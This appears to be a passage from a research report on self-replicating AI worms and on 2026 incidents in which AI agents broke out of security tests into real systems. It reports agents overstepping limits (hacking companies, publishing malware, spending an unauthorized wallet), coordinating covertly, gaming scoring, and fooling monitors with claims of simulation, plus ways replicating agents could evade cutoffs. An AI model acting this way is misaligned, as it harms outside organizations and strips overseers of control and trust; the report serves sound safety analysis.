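- GLM-5.2 directed the spread, but it was not the model that it installed. It is too large to run on an ordinary TV box, and the test does not establish that the smaller model could have continued the spread alone.

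The last of these matters most because lasting growth depends on the copies, as it did in Palisade's tests. Zhou and Freeman write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

Copies may make up for some of their weakness by sharing experience. According to 华尔街见闻, passing notes on past errors from one generation to the next raised the rate of successful installation from 45 percent to as much as 84 percent. At the higher rate, a copy would need 1.2 targets on average to replace itself instead of 2.2, if everything else went well. The notes are tiny compared with the weights, so sending them takes almost no bandwidth.

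### Growth over weeks instead of minutes

Zhou and Freeman expect that such a worm might take days to double. According to 虎嗅网, they estimate that setting up the software on one new host without optimization would take 71 to 150 hours for Gemma4-26B-A4B and 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B. At 0.39 tokens a second, the Gemma range corresponds to about 100,000 to 210,000 tokens.

They used Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than 2 million devices, many of them cheap TV boxes, to illustrate the scale. In groups of 15, these devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model. Growing from one copy to that number takes 17 doublings. If each set-up produced one new copy and nothing went wrong, the worm would need between seven weeks and three and a half months, whereas Slammer infected most of its hosts in ten minutes.

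Such slow growth gives people time to respond, but only if they notice and can reach the devices. Conficker spread slowly too, and efforts to clean it up largely failed. Owners of cheap TV boxes are probably even less likely to install a patch than owners of Windows computers, and some manufacturers never release one.

All 2 million devices together would have about as much computing power as 40 H100s, a type of Nvidia processor used in data centers. 华尔街见闻 puts their combined output at 80,000 tokens a second, although 133,000 copies producing 0.39 tokens a second each would total only about 52,000. The worm would consist of many very slow agents, and growth would add more of them without making each one faster.

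Zhou and Freeman warn that the worm would be hard to shut down because it has no central point. That is true of the worm as a whole, since unplugging one TV box would barely affect it. An individual copy is much more fragile because it needs all 15 of its boxes, unless other boxes hold the same layers.

Suppose that each box has a 1 percent chance per day of being lost for good, perhaps because its owner throws it out. A copy that needs 71 hours to produce another would have a 64 percent chance of lasting that long, and would produce an average of about 1.8 new copies over its lifetime. At 150 hours, the chance drops to 39 percent and the average to 0.6, so the worm would die out. The loss rate is invented, but the example shows how slow copying can bring the reproduction number below one even if defenders do nothing. Keeping the same layers on several boxes would help the worm, but each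 copy would then need more boxes.

### Free computing, but only on suitable machines

Guan and colleagues argue that once their worm runs on hijacked computers, each new infection costs the attacker nothing, so the attacker's budget no longer limits its spread. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes the worm as self-sufficient because it can use its victims' graphics processors to attack more computers.

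The argument is right about the attacker's bills. But the worm can grow exponentially only if new hosts add enough computing power, and in the main Toronto runs the supply was roughly fixed. If one infected host in ten can run the model and the other nine send their requests to it, each copy has a tenth of the computing power it would have if every host could run the model, so the number of copies takes ten times as long to double. If no host can run the model, the worm depends on computing power supplied by the attacker.

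People are most likely to watch the computers that have powerful processors. Companies buy them for demanding work and would notice if that work slowed down. At home, a graphics card drawing 400 watts day and night would use about 290 kilowatt-hours a month, enough to show up on an electricity bill, and the owner might notice the fan noise sooner. A worm could run only when the owner was away, but it would then grow more slowly.

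TV boxes attract less attention, but their computing power is worth very little. At $10 per million tokens, the 15 boxes would produce about 34 cents' worth of output a day. The 100,000 to 210,000 tokens that they needed three to six days to generate would cost $1 to $2 to buy. An agent with even a little money would do better to buy computing power than to steal it from such devices, unless it needed to avoid depending on a seller.

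### Whether agents can earn their keep

In 2024 METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined how rogue agents might fund themselves. *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, an AI-written summary from PulseAugur, says the researchers thought such agents could earn significant sums, for example by entering existing scam markets. They also thought agents could obtain substantial numbers of processors through unofficial channels, and that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down well-hidden groups of agents.

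METR nevertheless gave lower priority to setting a specific test threshold for this threat and chose to measure more general abilities, such as adapting to new situations and working independently. An agent would need these abilities to run a scam or a business, but measuring them doesn't show how much money it would make.

There is little direct evidence of how much AI agents could earn. RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers four abilities needed for replication, including obtaining resources. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five models that were leading at the time but are now old. They found that none posed a credible threat of copying itself, although the models succeeded at many of the steps and were improving rapidly. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. The shop lost money, but it was an early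 test of an honest business with staff as customers, so it is weak evidence of what a newer model could earn, especially through fraud.

Suppose an agent rents one processor for $3 an hour, or $72 a day. If it earns less than that, it eventually runs out of money. If it earns $100 a day, it can save $28 a day. If a new copy requires a deposit of one month's rent, $2,160, the agent could pay for one after about 77 days. If all copies earned the same amount and pooled their savings, their number would double about every 53 days.

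If earnings rose to $500 a day, the agent could pay the deposit after five days, and the number of copies would double every three and a half days. The doubling time therefore depends much more on what agents can earn than on the price of computing.

Earnings per copy would presumably fall as the agents competed with each other and with human criminals. If all the scams open to them brought in $50 million a year, that could support about 1,900 agents at $72 a day each. This is another case of saturation, in which the agents run short of victims' money rather than vulnerable computers. Banks and police could reduce the agents' income further by freezing accounts, although agents that also stole computing would need less money to keep running.

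### Agents that rely on a company's model

Many agents consist of instructions, notes and a program that sends requests to a model on a company's servers. Copying such an agent means copying these files but not the model. If the files take up a megabyte, the transfer takes less than a tenth of a second at 100 megabits per second. Almost any computer can run the program.

*Personality self replicators* argues that this makes agents such as those on OpenClaw a more immediate concern than models that steal their own weights. Weights are very large files, and some AI companies have begun to protect them. The essay also discusses Moltbunker, a supposed service for running agents on machines outside human control. It says the project is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but that a working equivalent could plausibly appear within a year.

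Agents that use a company's model instead of carrying their own weights avoid the limits of memory and file size, but the company can cut them off. If 10,000 copies use the same company's model, the company could in principle stop them all at once without finding any of the computers they run on. It also receives their requests, which may reveal what they are doing. Nobody has this kind of control over an agent that carries its own weights.

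But a company can cut off only the accounts it recognizes. Agents could use stolen accounts, or spread their requests over so many that each looked ordinary. An agent blocked by one company could also move to another, or to a business that rents out access to open-weight models. According to a comment on *Personality self replicators*, such an agent could switch models almost as easily as it rewrites its instructions. Cutting off accounts therefore works best when suppliers share information about the ones they have blocked.

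Paying for access can also limit an agent. An agent using stolen accounts runs until the owner notices the bill or the account reaches a spending cap. A cap enforced before each request would stop it much sooner than a monthly invoice.

Agents can use a company's model for difficult work and keep a small open-weight model as a reserve. If the company cut off access, they would be less capable but still running. Palisade's Claude and GPT agents came close to this when they installed Qwen models. A powerful model could also break into a machine and leave a smaller one there. Watkins's point that Mythos is too large to copy itself does not cover this route. How far the smaller model could spread would depend on its own abilities.

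### What changes as small models improve

If a smaller model could do the same work, the limits set by memory, file size and speed would all weaken. A model with 1 billion parameters, if it were good enough, would fit on one TV box. At the speed Saxton measured, it would write 33 times as fast as the network of 15 boxes, and a worm could transfer it in a minute instead of over an hour. The copy would no longer fail when one of 14 other boxes disappeared. Many more devices could host the model, so it could make more copies before reaching saturation.

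No model of that size is close to this yet, but somewhat larger ones are improving quickly. Zhou and Freeman estimate that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2's level in their test by the end of 2026. They based this on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, according to 虎嗅网. The best small open-weight models had gained about 13.7 points a year, and at that rate they would gain about three points between the study's publication in October and the end of the year.

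The index measures general ability, however, so two models with the same score may differ greatly in how well they break into devices or repair a failed installation. Zhou and Freeman say only that small replicators may be possible soon after models reach this level. A model with 30 billion parameters would still need something like the 15 linked boxes, or a much better computer, so it would remain slow on cheap devices.

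Better models weaken some limits more than others. Agents that use a company's model already have a strong one, so smaller models help them mainly as a backup. More capable models might earn more, but their ability does not increase the amount of money available to steal. Every copy also still needs a way into its next host. In Anthropic's spreading test, that was a debugging port without a password, and nobody has yet repeated the test with the port closed.

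## AI agents that entered real systems in 2026 and what stopped them

The AI-driven worms of 2026 spread only inside test networks. Other AI agents broke into real organizations' systems that year, although nobody had told them to harm outsiders. Most were taking security tests or doing research for their developers, and they overstepped the limits of a task while trying to complete it.

An AI agent with a bounded task may stop once the task is done, a limit that worms lack. The selling program in the flash crash had such an end point, but Knight Capital's Power Peg had lost its end point and kept trading.

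An agent's run lasts until one of these things happens:

- It finishes the task.
- It reaches a limit on time or spending.
- It decides to stop.
- It loses access to its target.
- People step in.

If the task is impossible, something other than success has to end the run.

### Four incidents in Anthropic's security tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems. In each test, the agent had to break into a practice machine and find secret text called the flag. Anthropic had told the agents they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. Each agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours, without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic builds into its public products.

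| Model | Why it left the exercise | What it did outside | What ended the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally cut off its own target and could not quit | Took over a machine, collected logins and read one person's personal information | It used up its computing budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag | Copied user records from a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
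| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan involved a public software library | Published a malicious program that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into one company's systems and downloaded files | It recognized a real company and stopped |

No run in the table ended because the agent had finished or somebody had noticed. Anthropic describes only one of the four Opus 4.7 runs in detail and does not explain why the company's system stopped responding.

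Lack of money slowed Mythos 5 but did not stop it. It needed an email account to publish its program, and it tried but failed to find money to pay for a phone number to open one. It eventually found a free email service. The agent had settled on its plan within 70 actions but published the program only after about 1,400. The library's security system removed the program within an hour, but the agent was preparing another when its time ran out.

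The internal research model is the only one of the four that stopped itself. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated this as an encouraging sign because it was the newest of the three models then known to be involved. But when researchers later replayed the run from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of the replays. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would take about 120 actions to reach a 50 percent chance of having stopped and about 400 to reach 90 percent. Anthropic warns that the decisions may not be independent, in which case the model might have continued indefinitely.

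Whether an agent stops also depends on whether it recognizes that a system is real. Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation and labeled only 1 percent of the evidence it saw as a sign of the real internet. When researchers showed the same evidence to fresh copies of the model one piece at a time, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. In July Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on the setup error, but by September it had concluded that the agents' reasoning was also biased toward continuing.

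### Hundreds of agents inside Hugging Face

The largest known incident began with a test that required OpenAI's agents to exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they found ways to reach the internet and leave one another messages.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

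The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They later gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI reports the incident did not affect its customers' data.

Overload had revealed the agents early, as it did the Morris worm, but the response was incomplete. On July 4 their activity brought down an internal service that supplied them with software. OpenAI's security team closed one weakness and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages. Another team had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders of the July response did not know how significant this was. OpenAI resumed the tests, and by July 8 the agents had found a new way to exchange messages.

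Many of the runs ended early on July 12, and activity on the message board dropped sharply the next day. Wijk and colleagues do not know why these runs ended. Many of them belonged to two batches that had started at different times, so the same time limit for every run would not explain it. Other agents kept attacking OpenAI's network until July 19, when a security alert led staff to investigate and start stopping the runs. Their intervention ended the incident more than a week after the agents had entered Hugging Face.

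### The Medicare breach and other cases

The breach of an Australian Medicare portal was much smaller. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia.

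*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. The agent also created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or other personal information, or that it had deleted anything. It is unclear what ended the run. The agent may have finished its research or reached a limit.

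*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. In one, an agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and paid from it to complete a task. Both agents questioned in their written reasoning whether their actions were acceptable, then went ahead. The payment shows that a small budget may not limit an agent that can spend other people's money.

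Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The test intentionally gave the agent internet access.

Most of what outsiders know about such incidents comes from the agents' developers. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection that predates the summer's cases, includes 24 incidents from public sources, all of them from documents published by Anthropic or OpenAI. Other companies' agents may have behaved no better, since a company that does not search its records or publish the results adds nothing to the count.

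### Late detection and late disclosure

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach, during a review of billions of stored runs, and had recorded it by August 12. It took at least 29 more days to email Services Australia. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff saw it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email.

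Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI could have shortened the last four weeks of the delay by sending the email sooner, but only better monitoring could have shortened the eight weeks before that.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When it told those affected or the public |
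|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | January | August | By September |
| Anthropic, the other three | From April | July 24 | July 27 |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 |
| Cryptocurrency payment | June 26 | September | October |
| Hugging Face | From July 10 | July 19 to 20 | July 21 |

In all of these cases, the developers probably took longer to detect the incidents than to disclose them. The evidence had been in their records all along, but nobody had looked for it. Anthropic started its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. By the next day it had identified three incidents, but the search missed the oldest one. Knight Capital's staff had likewise left warning emails unread.

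The victims often didn't notice the break-ins either. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organizations involved in the incidents it found in July, and neither had detected anything. Hugging Face did notice its attack, perhaps because it involved hundreds of agents rather than one, and reported it publicly on July 16, three days before the alert at OpenAI.

Even very obvious activity can go unnoticed on a site that nobody monitors. OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that the agents also reached other sites.

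The wiki incident is also the clearest example of late disclosure. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI had known about it for weeks but chose not to publish it because it resembled incidents the company had already shared. Outside researchers published it instead. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events.

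### Whether monitoring would have caught them

OpenAI and Anthropic have tested newer monitoring systems on their incidents. OpenAI found that its current system, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Anthropic's new blocking monitors, which can halt a run, also caught the behavior reliably.

Another Anthropic monitor, which reviews runs after they end, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions. The monitor is also an AI model, and it classified the actions as harmless because of Mythos 5's claims to be in a simulation. When researchers gave it only the actions and their results, without Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent.

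Monitoring would probably work less well against a new kind of incident than it did in these tests, because in the tests the companies already knew what they were looking for. Some agents have also interfered with monitoring. Fortune reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its newer Astra model reveals substantially less about possible misbehavior.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggers its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That is short compared with Anthropic's runs, which lasted 10 to 34 hours. But Knight Capital's whole failure lasted only 45 minutes, so a pause after 30 minutes would have prevented at most the last 15.

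### Tasks the agents could not finish

Finishing the task did little to limit these incidents because most of the agents were stuck. Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its practice target before it found the real company. The internal research model began searching elsewhere only after its practice machine had shut down. The machine had a time limit, but the agent kept running after the shutdown, which helped cause the break-in. The Opus 4.6 agent tried to give up eight times, but a setup error kept the quit command from working.

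The same pattern appears at OpenAI. Before the incident, its models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

Many agents at OpenAI also kept going after they had the answer. Completing a task limits an agent only if the agent can tell that it has finished, and these agents could not. They had worked out how to get the correct flag by cheating, but they believed that the scoring program would check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do. Some agents spent days attacking Hugging Face for information about the scoring, although this could not raise their scores.

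Giving an agent a working way to quit can help, especially early on. In replays, Anthropic offered the internal research model a command that would end the task without a penalty. When replays started at the point where the target shut down, the model always quit within four turns. When they started later, with the model already investigating the internet, it quit within ten turns only 40 percent of the time.

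Reminders also lost their effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when a reminder of what it was allowed to touch was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent when the reminder was three turns old.

Open-ended tasks offer even less protection. There is always more to learn about medical spending, and an agent that has to keep a website running is never done. An agent with such a task stops only if it reaches a limit, decides to stop, loses access or is interrupted.

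### Time limits, budgets and repeated runs

Limits on time and computing ended two of Anthropic's incidents, but only after the agents had broken into real systems. Tighter limits might have prevented the break-ins. The three agents with published timelines began to attack or infect outside systems after about 770, 1,400 and 1,820 actions, so a cap of 700 actions would have stopped all three before that point. But the cap would also have stopped long tasks that were going well, and an agent with an easier plan could do harm much sooner. Mythos 5 reached the internet after only 30 actions.

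A cap on each run is also a weak limit when there are many runs. Four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. At OpenAI, agents that started on July 10 and 11 used the message board to continue the work of earlier ones, so the group could achieve more than any single agent's budget would have allowed.

Large numbers of runs also make rare failures likely. In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs had entered real systems. At that rate, a developer should expect about four such runs in every 100,000.

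Having no money of their own did not limit the agents, because the developers paid for the computing. OpenAI withheld some figures on the scale of the runs, so outsiders cannot work out how much the agents wasted after they had the answer. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models just to investigate the incident. A spending cap on the whole test, enforced before each request, would have limited the total cost however many agents took part, but not the harm they could do before they reached the cap.
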